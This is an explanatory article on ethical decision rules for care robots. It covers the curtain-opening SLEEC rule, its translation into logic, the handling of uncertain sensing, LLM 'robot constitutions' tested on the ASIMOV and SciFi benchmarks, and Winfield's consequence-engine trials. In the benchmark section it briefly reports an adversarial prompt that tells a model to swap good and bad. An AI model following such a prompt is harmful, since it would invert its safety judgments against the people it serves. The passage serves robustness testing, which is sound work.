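# Ethical decision rules for social robots and uncertain knowledge of the people they affect

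## Social robots, ethical decision rules and three kinds of uncertainty

A social robot has a body and is designed to interact with people in settings such as homes, care centres and schools. Researchers in machine ethics, the branch of AI ethics that tries to make machines behave morally, study how such a robot could choose among its actions on ethical grounds. Many of the field's worked examples concern care robots, which Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) define in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* as social robots for physical or emotional care tasks. Much of the subject's difficulty arises because a care robot acts on people whose wishes, condition and beliefs it can only estimate.

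Thousands of these machines are already in use. In South Korea, local authorities provide talking companion dolls to older people who live alone, and the start-up Hyodol counts about 14,500 of its own dolls in homes and nursing homes, according to The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea*. Barcelona runs a pilot for people in the early stages of cognitive decline. NDTV's *Dancing Robots Bring Support, Company To Barcelona Elderly* reports 600 robots in homes and care centres there, though that may be the number bought. Noticia's *В 250 барселонских квартирах уже поселились роботы-компаньоны* (2026) gives 600 purchases and 250 equipped flats, and names a different model. In *Could robots help tackle loneliness?*, Cardiff University academics Galvez Trigo and Willis judge that current technology is best at monitoring and prompting, and that it cannot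 yet wash people, dress them or help them up after a fall.

### Why ordinary tasks need ethical verdicts

Even a reminder can be a kindness or a nuisance, depending on whether the person has forgotten lunch or decided to skip it, and on how much he minds being reminded. Associated Press' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot in New Hampshire that prompts Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with a brain injury and dementia, to eat lunch and drink water, and asks him for a yes or no before it starts an exercise video. In The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?*, a man in his sixties said that his doll's constant reminders to drink, eat, take his medicine and go outside annoyed him at first; later he was getting up earlier and going for walks. The designers of a meal-preparation robot in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural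 Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gave it the option of postponing the mealtime reminder, so someone has to decide when it should.

Reporting illness raises a different conflict. The same paper argues from the duty of care that a robot that can notice illness should also be able to alert staff. But an alert gives a third party information about someone's body. Hyodol's users must consent before recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain go to welfare workers.

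A robot's encouragement can turn into pressure. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. If a patient does fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them to finish. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are and whether they would like a longer rest or some water. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session.

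A user may also refuse medicine and come to harm, which gives the robot a reason to respect the decision and a reason to prevent the harm. In other cases, the robot may have to refuse the user. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) describe such decisions as choices of one value over another, such as safety over autonomy, which machines often make in far from ideal conditions.

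### What an ethical decision rule is

An ethical decision rule is a precise procedure that takes a description of a situation and says which actions are permitted, forbidden or required. Mathematically it is a function. With *s* for the description and *a* for an action open to the robot,

V(*a*, *s*) ∈ {permitted, forbidden, required}.

A decision rule gives a verdict on each action in a given situation. "Required" means that every alternative is forbidden, and "permitted" means that the robot may do the action or not. Some rules first score every action and derive the verdicts from the scores, but they still fit this form.

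The rule is a function, so it gives the same verdict to any two situations with the same description. If *s* has no entry for whether the window faces a street or a blank wall, the rule cannot treat the two differently, however much the difference matters to the person in the room. Choosing the entries is therefore an ethical choice. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) sets out the common written format, in which the entries are typically true-or-false conditions on "sensed variables" and the outputs are obligations to act.

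A social robot responds to a person in four steps: sensing, estimating, judging and acting. Townsend and colleagues use the example of a robot, still under development, that helps people dress at home. Its cameras record the user, its microphone picks up speech, and a smart watch supplies biometric readings. Software turns these signals into claims about the user: the position of the limbs, whether the user has fallen, and whether the voice and face show distress. The ethical decision rule takes these claims as input and determines which actions are permitted or required. The robot then carries out such an action, for instance by sending a command to the motor that draws the curtains.

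The rule operates on the robot's estimate of the situation, *ŝ*, rather than on the situation itself, so the robot acts on V(*a*, *ŝ*). If the estimate is wrong, the robot may do the wrong thing even when the rule works as intended.

### The curtain example

A user asks a care robot to open the curtains, and the robot is not sure whether the user is dressed.

Townsend and colleagues built the rule for this case in stages. They started from respect for the user's autonomy, which means the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. Open curtains can expose the user, so they added a privacy exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed if the user is undressed and explains why. Refusing can also do harm, so a further exception has the robot open the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed. Such rules are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical,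 empathetic and cultural norms behind them, and logicians have since put this one into several formal notations. Once the user has made the request, the rule depends on whether the user is undressed and whether the user is highly distressed. Of the four possible situations, it forbids opening the curtains only when the user is undressed and not highly distressed.

The following values are invented so that the example can be worked through with numbers. They leave out distress so that only one fact about the user is uncertain.

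| | User is dressed | User is undressed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot opens the curtains | +2 | −20 |
| Robot refuses | −2 | 0 |

Opening the curtains for a dressed user is a small good because it grants a reasonable wish. Refusing a dressed user is a small wrong because it irritates them and disrespects their control over their own home. Refusing an undressed user counts as neutral. Exposing an undressed user is by far the worst of the four outcomes. The numbers are meant to reflect that asymmetry, though other people might well choose different ones.

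Two terms from decision theory help apply such values when a robot is unsure. The robot's *credence* in a claim is the probability it assigns to the claim, given its evidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, if the robot has a credence of 0.5 that the user is undressed, opening has an expected value of −9 and refusing has an expected value of −1.

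Philosophers also distinguish two senses in which an action can be right. An action is right in the *fact-relative* sense if it is what the agent should do given all the facts, including those the agent cannot know. It is right in the *evidence-relative* sense if it is what the agent should do given the evidence it has. Suppose the robot's camera shows a user sitting at a table in a shirt, but the table hides the fact that the user is wearing nothing below the waist. If the robot opens the curtains, it may have acted rightly given its evidence but wrongly given the facts. If a robot with a broken camera opens the curtains on a guess and the user turns out to be dressed, it may have acted rightly given the facts but wrongly given its evidence.

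The published rule is ambiguous between the two. Its exception applies if the user "is undressed", but no robot has direct access to that fact. Whoever turns the rule into software must replace this condition with one the robot can check, such as "the robot's credence that the user is undressed is above a certain threshold". The rule doesn't specify the threshold, which determines how often the robot will refuse people who are fully clothed.

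### Three kinds of uncertainty

Doubt about whether the user is dressed is uncertainty about a *person's state*. A state is any fact about a person that the rule may depend on, including physical condition, feelings, wishes, beliefs, intentions, consent and the capacity to decide. A blanket may hide the user's legs, or the room may be dark. The robot may also be unsure what the user believes. Someone who knows that she is undressed and still asks for the curtains to be opened has made a choice, but someone with dementia who has forgotten that she is undressed can ask in the same words without having made that choice.

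A robot could know all of this and still not know what opening the curtains will cause, since there may be nobody outside. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further exception for night-time with the lights off, when open curtains expose no one. In a companion rule, they let the robot leave the curtains open while it dresses a user on the third floor or above. Both exceptions replace a prediction about who can see in with a fact that is easy to check. This will sometimes fail, for instance when another tall building stands across the road. The robot also cannot be sure whether refusing to open the curtains will upset the user.

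*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is valuable or which ethical theory is correct, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. Suppose the robot knows that the user is undressed, that a neighbour will see her if it opens the curtains, and that she does not care. Anyone who thinks privacy is the user's own to waive will say the robot should open them, but someone who thinks a carer should protect a person's dignity even against that person's present wishes may disagree. That the user does not mind is a fact about her state, but how much it should count is a moral question. The figure of −20 in the table also depends on an unstated answer to that question. Townsend and colleagues leave the weighing to stakeholders (users, carers, lawyers and others), decline to rank their principles in advance, and accept that some conflicts may have no resolution.

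It helps to separate the three kinds of uncertainty because different things reduce them. A better camera, or the question "Are you dressed?", can reduce uncertainty about the user's state, and knowing the street outside can reduce uncertainty about the effects. None of these resolves the third uncertainty, which is how many needless refusals are as bad as one exposure.

Vague words cause a further problem that is easy to confuse with uncertainty. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) let a user score types of clothing by how far they count towards being dressed: 1 for a dress, 0.8 for a nightgown or robe, and 0.4 for a T-shirt or other top. The threshold for "dressed" is 0.8, so a user in one sock and a hat, who reaches 0.23, counts as undressed. These scores are degrees of truth, which measure how far a vague description applies. The 0.4 for a T-shirt does not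 mean a 40 per cent chance that its wearer is dressed, since the robot may see the T-shirt perfectly clearly and still give it that score.

### How machine ethics came to take the facts as given

The phrase "machine ethics" goes back to a 1987 magazine article, but the field took shape in the 2000s, around a workshop in 2004 and a symposium in 2005, both held under the main American association for AI research. Much of the early work concerned the judging step. Researchers asked which moral theory a machine should follow and how to write it down so that a program could apply it. In 2007 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that machines need an explicit representation of ethical principles, and they showed in a narrow domain that a program could extract a principle from examples of ethical judgements. People had already described those examples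 in ethical terms, including whether a patient understood his choice, so the program did not have to find that out.

Assuming clean inputs was a sensible research strategy, because nobody can tell whether a program reasons well about privacy if it also keeps mistaking dressing gowns for coats. But later work still makes this assumption. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to run the curtain rule on real robot software. One component monitors the conditions in the rule, another selects the matching version of the robot's behaviour, and the robot executes that version when the request arrives. The paper's formal definition starts from a given context in which each condition either holds or does not, so it cannot represent a credence.

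Townsend and colleagues place one limit on what a rule may refer to, which is that it cannot involve emotion recognition if the robot has no means of recognising emotions. A robot can meet this requirement with a detector that works badly. Galvez Trigo and Willis cite a review which found that systems that read emotion from faces performed worst on older faces, and that anger and neutral expressions were among the least reliably identified. The final exception in the curtain rule, for a highly distressed user, depends partly on a reading of this kind.

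## Written rules with exceptions

Engineers have two main ways to make a robot follow rules written in ordinary language. They can translate the rules into logic, so that a program derives each verdict from a list of facts. Or they can give the text unchanged to a large language model, which is trained on a huge body of writing, or to a vision-language model, which also takes images. The curtain rule comes from the first approach, and the steps that led to it explain several of its oddities.

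### From a principle to a rule

A robot cannot carry out "privacy" as an instruction. Townsend and colleagues devised a five-stage method for users, carers, lawyers and engineers to turn such a principle into a rule for a particular robot.

They first list the principles that matter in the setting. They start with the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and not harming others, with no fixed order of priority. They then add principles from bioethics, law and professional codes. For the dressing robot, they selected beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and privacy.

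In the second stage, the group looks for proxies for each principle, meaning concrete things that can stand in for it. Consent and following the user's instructions are proxies for autonomy. The proxies for privacy are who can see the user and who can see her data. The developers then list what the robot can do, and the group asks which proxies each capability affects. Voice recognition affects autonomy because it lets the user give instructions, and control of the curtains affects visual privacy. Wherever a capability affects a proxy, the group can write a preliminary rule. For example, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, and it calls the support team by video if the user is distressed and fully dressed. The robot can also make voice-only calls, because a distressed user may be undressed.

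A proxy does not always match the principle it stands for. A user's instruction usually expresses their autonomy, but a confused user may give one that does not. Townsend and colleagues accept that their privacy rules capture only part of what privacy means, and the same is presumably true for autonomy.

The other three stages form a loop. The group looks for ways that following the preliminary rule could damage another principle, tries to settle any conflict by judging which principle matters most in that setting, and then writes an exception clause. It records how the new clause affects each principle and how severely, and checks the extended rule for new problems.

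Townsend and colleagues found that the clause that keeps the curtains closed helps privacy and explainability but harms autonomy and psychological health. Because they rated the user's possible distress as a severe harm, they repeated the process and added the clause for highly distressed users. That clause helps autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy. The group stops refining the rule when further changes would no longer make it more confident in the rule. They do not expect any list of exceptions to be complete, and they cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

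The finished rule doesn't specify what caused the distress. If an undressed user is highly distressed because she is in pain and asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot must open them, even though no refusal has upset her.

The rule can also require opposite actions within a minute. Suppose an undressed user calmly asks the robot to open the curtains, and the robot's refusal and explanation upset her badly. If she asks again, the rule requires the robot to open them, although she is still undressed. The stakeholders may want this, since they wrote the clause to prevent such distress, but it makes the user's privacy depend on how well the robot reads her mood. If the distress detector gives a false alarm, she loses the protection.

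### Translating the rule into logic

Each finished rule has the form "when C then A, unless D, in which case B", where C and D are conditions and A and B are responses. Further exceptions can follow. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* translates sentences of this form into propositional logic, which joins or negates whole statements with words such as "and", "if" and "not".

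The first step is to give each separate statement a letter. This takes some care, because one word can have two jobs. In the curtain rule, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains, which is a request, and the robot "tells" the user why it won't, which is an explanation. The letters for the curtain rule are:

- *a*: the user asks the robot to open the curtains
- *d*: the user is dressed
- *h*: the user is highly distressed
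- *o*: the robot ought to open the curtains
- *n*: the robot ought not to open the curtains
- *s*: the robot ought to say why it is keeping them closed

The robot has to find out *a*, *d* and *h* by sensing. The other three are duties, which the rule derives.

The second step turns each "unless D, in which case B" into a pair of conditionals. If D is false, the earlier response stands, and if D is true, B replaces it. Writing ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the curtain rule becomes

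(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*).

The same recipe works for a rule of any length. Let C₀ be the condition that triggers the rule, C₁ to Cₙ the exceptions in order, and O₀ to Oₙ the matching responses. Then

For each *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, Oᵢ follows if C₀ through Cᵢ all hold and Cᵢ₊₁ does not. If C₀ through Cₙ all hold, Oₙ follows.

The robot goes down the list of exceptions until it reaches one that does not hold, then gives the response just before that exception. If all the exceptions hold, it gives the last response.

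Once the user has asked, the curtain rule gives these results:

| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | Part of the formula that applies | Duty | Verdict on opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | First | Open | Required |
| No | Yes | First | Open | Required |
| Yes | No | Second | Keep closed and say why | Forbidden |
| Yes | Yes | Third | Open | Required |

A standard logic program can derive each row. It adds the facts to the formula and checks whether a duty holds under every assignment of true and false that satisfies both. For a user who is dressed and highly distressed, it derives the duty to open but no duty to refuse or explain.

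If the user has not asked, *a* is false and all three conditionals are true whatever the duties are, so no duty follows. The rule then forbids nothing, and the robot may open the curtains on an undressed user who never asked it to. Some other rule has to prevent this. Townsend and colleagues have one that requires the curtains to be closed while the robot dresses the user, but it doesn't cover someone who is undressed for another reason.

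The formula also misses the obvious conflict between "ought to open" (*o*) and "ought not to open" (*n*), because it treats them as unrelated statements that can both be true. A set of rules that requires both will pass a consistency test unless someone adds the statement ¬(*o* ∧ *n*). Dedicated tools for finding conflicts between rules likewise depend on someone having stated which duties exclude each other.

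Large rule sets can be slow to reason with. The same paper proves that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, so in the worst case every known method may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the set. This hardly matters for the curtain rule, because three facts have only eight combinations.

### What "unless" means

Most people who hear "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" will conclude that it keeps them closed if she is. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* treats that conclusion as a suggestion rather than part of the sentence's meaning. It relies on a test from the philosopher Paul Grice: if a speaker can cancel a suggestion without contradicting herself, it is not part of what she literally said. For example, someone can say that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, then add without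 contradiction that she may join remotely from Rome. So "P unless Q" means only "if not Q, then P", as the logician W. V. O. Quine read it.

How "unless" is read affects when the robot must open or close the curtains. If "unless" meant "if and only if not", the first exception would require closed curtains for every undressed user, and the second would require open curtains for undressed users who are also highly distressed. The robot would then have contradictory duties in the very case for which the stakeholders wrote the second exception. Quine's reading avoids the contradiction, but it means that a robot that opens the curtains for everyone complies with "open the curtains unless the user is undressed". Only the words after "in which case" protect the user's privacy, so a rule-writer who omits them because they seem obvious leaves it unprotected.

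"If not Q, then P" is logically equivalent to "P or Q". In January 2026, Assadi and Inverardi objected that reading "unless" as "or" produces inconsistencies. They point out that *p* ∨ *q* ∨ *r* is not equivalent to (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (*p* ∨ *r*), where ∨ stands for "or" and ∧ for "and". If only *q* is true, the first formula is true and the second is false. Both look like fair renderings of "*p* unless *q*, unless *r*". The first treats the sentence as one chain, and the second attaches each exception to *p* separately. Two engineers who both read "unless" as "or" could therefore build robots that behave differently.

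Strictly speaking, this is an ambiguity rather than a contradiction, and it is a less serious problem for the curtain rule's formula than the objection implies. Each "unless" in that formula has its own "in which case", and the translation specifies how the clauses nest.

The translation paper also mentions a possible alternative way to nest the exceptions. The adopted version attaches each exception to the response just before it, so distress matters only when the robot would otherwise refuse. In the alternative, the last exception overrides everything before it. Both versions give the same result for the curtain rule because its first and last responses are the same. Suppose instead that the last response were "call the support team", and that a dressed but highly distressed user asks for the curtains to be opened. The robot opens them in the adopted version, but in the alternative it calls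 the support team and has no duty to open them. The English sentence could mean either, so somebody has to ask the stakeholders which they meant.

To repair the rule, Assadi and Inverardi drop "unless" altogether. In their version, if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, it does not open them; else it opens them. This matches the truth table on opening the curtains in all four rows, so the repair changes the rule's wording but almost nothing about how the robot treats the user. It does remove the robot's duty to explain a refusal, and a user whose request is silently ignored may well think the robot is broken.

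Their general template turns "when *c*₀ then *a*₀, unless *c*₁ in which case *a*₁" into "if *c*₀ then *a*₀, else if *c*₁ then *a*₁". If an engineer copies this literally, with the user's request as *c*₀, the robot opens the curtains whenever the user asks, without checking the exceptions. Their curtain rule works because they rewrote the conditions and put "the user is dressed" first. A program can easily run the if-then-else form, but a person must first rearrange the original rule by hand and can make mistakes in doing so.

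### When a fact is missing

The truth table has no row for cases where the robot cannot tell whether the user is dressed. The result in those cases depends on the kind of logic the engineers use.

In ordinary propositional logic, an unknown statement may be true or false, and a duty follows only if it holds both ways. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* also gives versions of the rule in two logic programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming. These count any fact that is missing from the program as false. After a request, the two approaches compare as follows:

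| What the robot has established | Propositional logic | Logic program |
|---|---|---|
| The user is dressed | Open | Open |
| The user is highly distressed | Open | Open |
| The user is undressed | No duty follows | Keep closed and say why |
| Nothing about clothing or distress | No duty follows | Keep closed and say why |

The second row shows that a robot does not always need every fact. If the user is highly distressed, the rule requires the robot to open the curtains whether or not she is dressed, so it does not need to check her clothing first.

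The last row is more worrying. With propositional logic, the robot has no duty to open the curtains or to keep them closed, so its designers must decide what it does in that case. The logic program always gives an answer, but because its basic fact is "dressed", it counts a user whom the robot cannot see as undressed. The robot then refuses and tells her that it cannot open the curtains while she is undressed, even if she is in fact dressed.

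That default is cautious only because the programmer made "dressed" the basic fact. If the programmer had chosen "undressed" instead, a missing reading would count as dressed and the robot would open the curtains. The two programs would express the same rule and lead the robot to act differently only when a sensor fails.

Neither approach can represent how probable something is. Whether a robot's credence that the user is undressed is 0.1 or 0.45, it must set *d* to true or false, or leave it out, before the logic can start. Degrees of truth would not help, since they are not probabilities.

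### Giving the text to a model

Leaving the rules in plain English is a recent alternative to translating them. In 2009, when someone asked roboticists whether they could build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a machine, they answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* because language models have removed the obstacle. The Google DeepMind team puts a list of English rules, which it calls a robot constitution, at the start of the model's prompt. The model then receives a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction, and determines whether the instruction violates the constitution. It can also provide a reason, the relevant rule and a better instruction.

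People can write a constitution, but the team had models write most of theirs. The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. One model proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. The first model then writes several situations to go with the edited picture, good and bad instructions for each situation, and rules that would forbid the bad instructions. One such rule is that the robot must never point a running chainsaw at a living being.

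In a further process, a model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. Stakeholders look for exceptions to a SLEEC rule in a similar loop. Each exception makes a SLEEC rule more specific, whereas the team found that the model's amended rules tended to become general and wordy.

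The two methods also involve people at different points. Townsend and colleagues hold that consulting the people concerned gives the rules their legitimacy. The DeepMind team asks people to review and edit a constitution after a model has generated it. That safeguard is reasonable for a page of rules, but the constitution that scored best in the team's tests has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and a care-home manager is unlikely to check it line by line.

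### The ASIMOV benchmark and SciFi-Benchmark

To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark. One part pairs altered photographs with instructions. For another, a model took 338,265 cases from a 2023 database of injuries treated in American emergency departments and rewrote them as everyday situations just before an accident. A third contains ethical dilemmas. The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions but only 1,140 human labels, all in the much smaller set used for evaluation. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model being tested agrees with the human label on whether an instruction is desirable or undesirable.

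In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) apply the same idea to fiction. They asked a language model to recall important decisions made by machines in 824 films, novels, television series and science books, and to invent alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, which are also part of the ASIMOV collection. Three people labelled 264 of the answers, drawn from 51 questions about six works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WALL-E*.

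Both papers also test the model under an adversarial prompt that tells it to swap good and bad but still follow any constitution it has. The figures below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversarial | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
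| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The ASIMOV paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the normal and adversarial results in the last row. Under normal conditions, the constitution in that row beats the model without rules by about four percentage points. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the model without a constitution has to judge whether an instruction is "desirable", which is a vaguer question than whether it violates a given text. Some constitutions lowered the score. One with 32 generated rules scored 79.1% under normal conditions, below the model without rules. The clearest benefit is resistance to the adversarial prompt, which matters for security but is little evidence that a robot will treat an ordinary user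 well.

A constitution of six generated rules raised Gemini's score on the injury questions from 89.74% to 94.67%. If each of the 163 human labels for those questions counts once, the difference is about eight answers.

In SciFi-Benchmark's main results, the best-known figure, 95.8%, is the score for Asimov's Three Laws after one round of automatic amendment, although the abstract presents it as a result of generated constitutions. The fictional machines' own decisions scored 21.2%. The amended laws scored only 45.0% under the adversarial prompt. The main figures cover only the 189 answers on which all three labellers agreed, which probably makes the test easier, as the paper acknowledges. Answers about whether to launch a nuclear strike are also a poor guide to how a robot will handle an everyday request, such as one about curtains.

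Neither benchmark seems to test what a robot does when it is unsure about a person's state. In the papers' main examples, the text states the relevant facts, such as that a 68-year-old woman cannot reach the top shelf of her closet, that a young child is watching a recycling robot with curiosity, or that the spacecraft computer from *2001* knows the crew suspect it of hiding something. One part of ASIMOV requires the model to look at a picture to interpret instructions such as "Place finger under this", but there the model has to identify an object rather than a person's state.

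The scoring would also make such a test difficult. Each instruction has one correct label, so a model gets no credit for answering that there is too little evidence to decide. In some of the SciFi answers, the machine seeks more information before it acts, and the labellers approved of several of these. But the questions concern matters such as whether humanity is a threat to the planet, which the labellers could answer without knowing anything about a particular person.

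The generated constitutions cover the problem more fully. One tells the robot not to assume that people consent, and to avoid assumptions about what they want or need, seeking clarification "whenever possible". Another warns against assumptions about a situation "without sufficient evidence". These instructions are sensible for a care robot, but they don't specify how much evidence is sufficient. Taken literally, "whenever possible" would require the robot to question a user every time she wanted daylight, even when she was fully dressed.

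### Tracing a wrong verdict

Suppose a user sits in an armchair with a blanket over her legs and asks the robot to open the curtains. She is calm, and she is undressed under the blanket. The robot opens the curtains anyway.

If the robot uses the logical rule, an engineer can trace the mistake. The record will show that *a* and *d* were set to true, so the first part of the formula applied and the duty to open followed. The rule worked, but the component that set *d* to true was wrong. The engineer can then improve the camera or change how the robot treats people under blankets, without changing the rule.

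If a vision-language model judged the scene, the engineer can't identify the cause of the error from the verdict alone. The model may have treated her as wearing trousers, or it may have registered that she might not be and still treated a blanket as enough. Any explanation it generates is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the verdict. The engineer could rerun the case with "she is undressed under the blanket" added to the text and see whether the answer changes. This would give some evidence about the source of the error, but the curtains would already have been open.

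A live demonstration in the ASIMOV paper shows how the two kinds of error are hard to separate. Sermanet and colleagues had a model watch a video call and produce a violation score from the probabilities it gave to the answers "true" and "false". Using a knife on a banana scored 0%, and using one on a hand scored 92%. In another trial, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. It had identified the banana correctly but misapplied the rule. It also flagged cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing, which the team treats as a moral question on which people disagree.

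One number has to cover all of this. For the curtains, with U for "the user is undressed" and V for "opening violates the rules", probability theory gives

P(V) = P(U) × P(V given U) + P(not U) × P(V given not U).

Suppose opening the curtains for a dressed user certainly violates no rule, so the last term is zero, and the model returns a score of 0.6. The model may assign a probability of 0.6 to the user being undressed and a probability of 1 to the rules forbidding opening the curtains if she is. Or it may assign a probability of 1 to her being undressed and only 0.6 to the rules forbidding it, perhaps because she has said that she doesn't mind. Turning on a light or asking a question could resolve the first uncertainty, but someone has to decide what the rules mean to resolve the second.

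The model does have one advantage, in that nobody needs to list the relevant facts beforehand. It might take into account that the window faces a blank wall, or that the user is reaching for her dressing gown. The logical rule has no letters for these facts. But the model still depends on the information it is given. The DeepMind team gives the example of a robot told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. No constitution can help in that case unless a trustworthy signal reveals what is in the package.

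An engineer could combine the two approaches by using a vision-language model only to judge whether the user is dressed and whether she is highly distressed, and leaving the verdict to the formula. This would make a wrong verdict traceable again, but it would lose the blank wall and the dressing gown.

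## Robots that rank predicted outcomes or balance duties

A robot that follows written rules can't choose an action when two rules conflict and nobody has written an exception. Some researchers therefore have the robot score each available action and take the highest-scoring one, so that it can nearly always choose. The scores can come from a simulation of each action's outcome, from a list of duties, or from an adjustable "character" that determines when the robot may break a rule. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two real robots with even limited moral principles, one built by Winfield's own group and the other by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson.

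### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. They call the simulator, together with the software that evaluates its results, a consequence engine. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and can overrule the controller's choice of action.

The engine received positions and directions of travel from a motion-tracking system in the laboratory. The team also supplied the location of a "hole", a virtual square 60 cm across on the arena floor. Every half second the engine took a fresh reading and simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. It predicted what would happen to the robot and to anyone else in the arena, assuming the others would keep going straight at their current speed.

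The team illustrates the scoring with a person walking towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the human. Here that action is "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole.

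The rule uses only the order of the scores, so replacing the 4 and the 10 with 1 and 1,000 would not change the robot's choice. It also gives the human absolute priority, so the robot would drive into the hole if that were the only way to spare someone a gentle bump.

The physical robot used a different calculation, in which the sizes of the numbers do matter. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes it as a weighted sum. Each move gained or lost points for how close it brought the robot to its destination and to the "humans", and for whether it endangered the robot or a "human". The robot took the move with the highest total. The team chose the weights so that danger to a human could rule out an otherwise excellent move.

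In the trials, other small robots stood in for humans. They could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and they drove straight at it. On its own, the ethical robot always got around the hole to its destination. When one "human" was in danger, the ethical robot rescued it every time by driving into its path, which triggered its obstacle avoidance and turned it away.

The team then added a second "human". Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, gives the results of 33 runs:

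| "Humans" saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot had time to save at least one "human", but in the failed runs it started towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither. Both "humans" started at equal distances from the hole, so the engine's scoring did not favour either rescue. The engine also kept no memory from one half-second to the next, so it gave no extra points to a rescue already under way. The successes depended a good deal on luck, because the robots never started from exactly the same places at exactly the same moment, and sometimes the engine detected one danger early enough for the robot to deal with it first.

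The robot's lack of memory was useful in the trials with one "human", because the stand-in didn't travel in a perfectly straight line and the robot corrected its prediction by starting afresh twice a second. A robot that committed itself to a rescue would have to distinguish a real change in the situation from a brief fluctuation in the measurements.

The scores above reproduce the tie. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form they could check formally, and had it add up the danger to all the humans. Intercepting either human gives 4 + 10 = 14, and ignoring both gives 20. The engine rules out ignoring both but cannot choose between the two rescues.

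Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair reason for not deciding whom the robot should save, a question others have since analysed with the principle of double effect. It is a weaker defence of letting the robot waver, since almost any ethical view would prefer saving one person at random to saving neither. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov's later fictional robots pick at random and then stick to the choice.

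Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that if consequences matter morally at all, the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot find the right action all things considered. The robot's team doesn't claim that an ethicist would call it ethical.

The trials are also weak evidence about protecting people. The team had programmed the stand-ins to drive straight ahead, so the engine's crude prediction was bound to be roughly right. A real pedestrian may have noticed the hole and be about to walk round it.

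### The Andersons' reminder robot

The Andersons asked when a robot should remind a patient to take a medicine and when it should tell someone that the patient hasn't. Commercial robots now come close to this task. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) reports that ElliQ, a companion robot, can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

In the Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to balance three duties. It should help the patient benefit from their medicine, prevent the harm of missing a dose, and respect the patient's autonomy. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most benefit that taking it could bring, and how many hours it takes for that harm to occur or that benefit to be lost. The robot can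 remind the patient, accept a refusal, or email the overseer.

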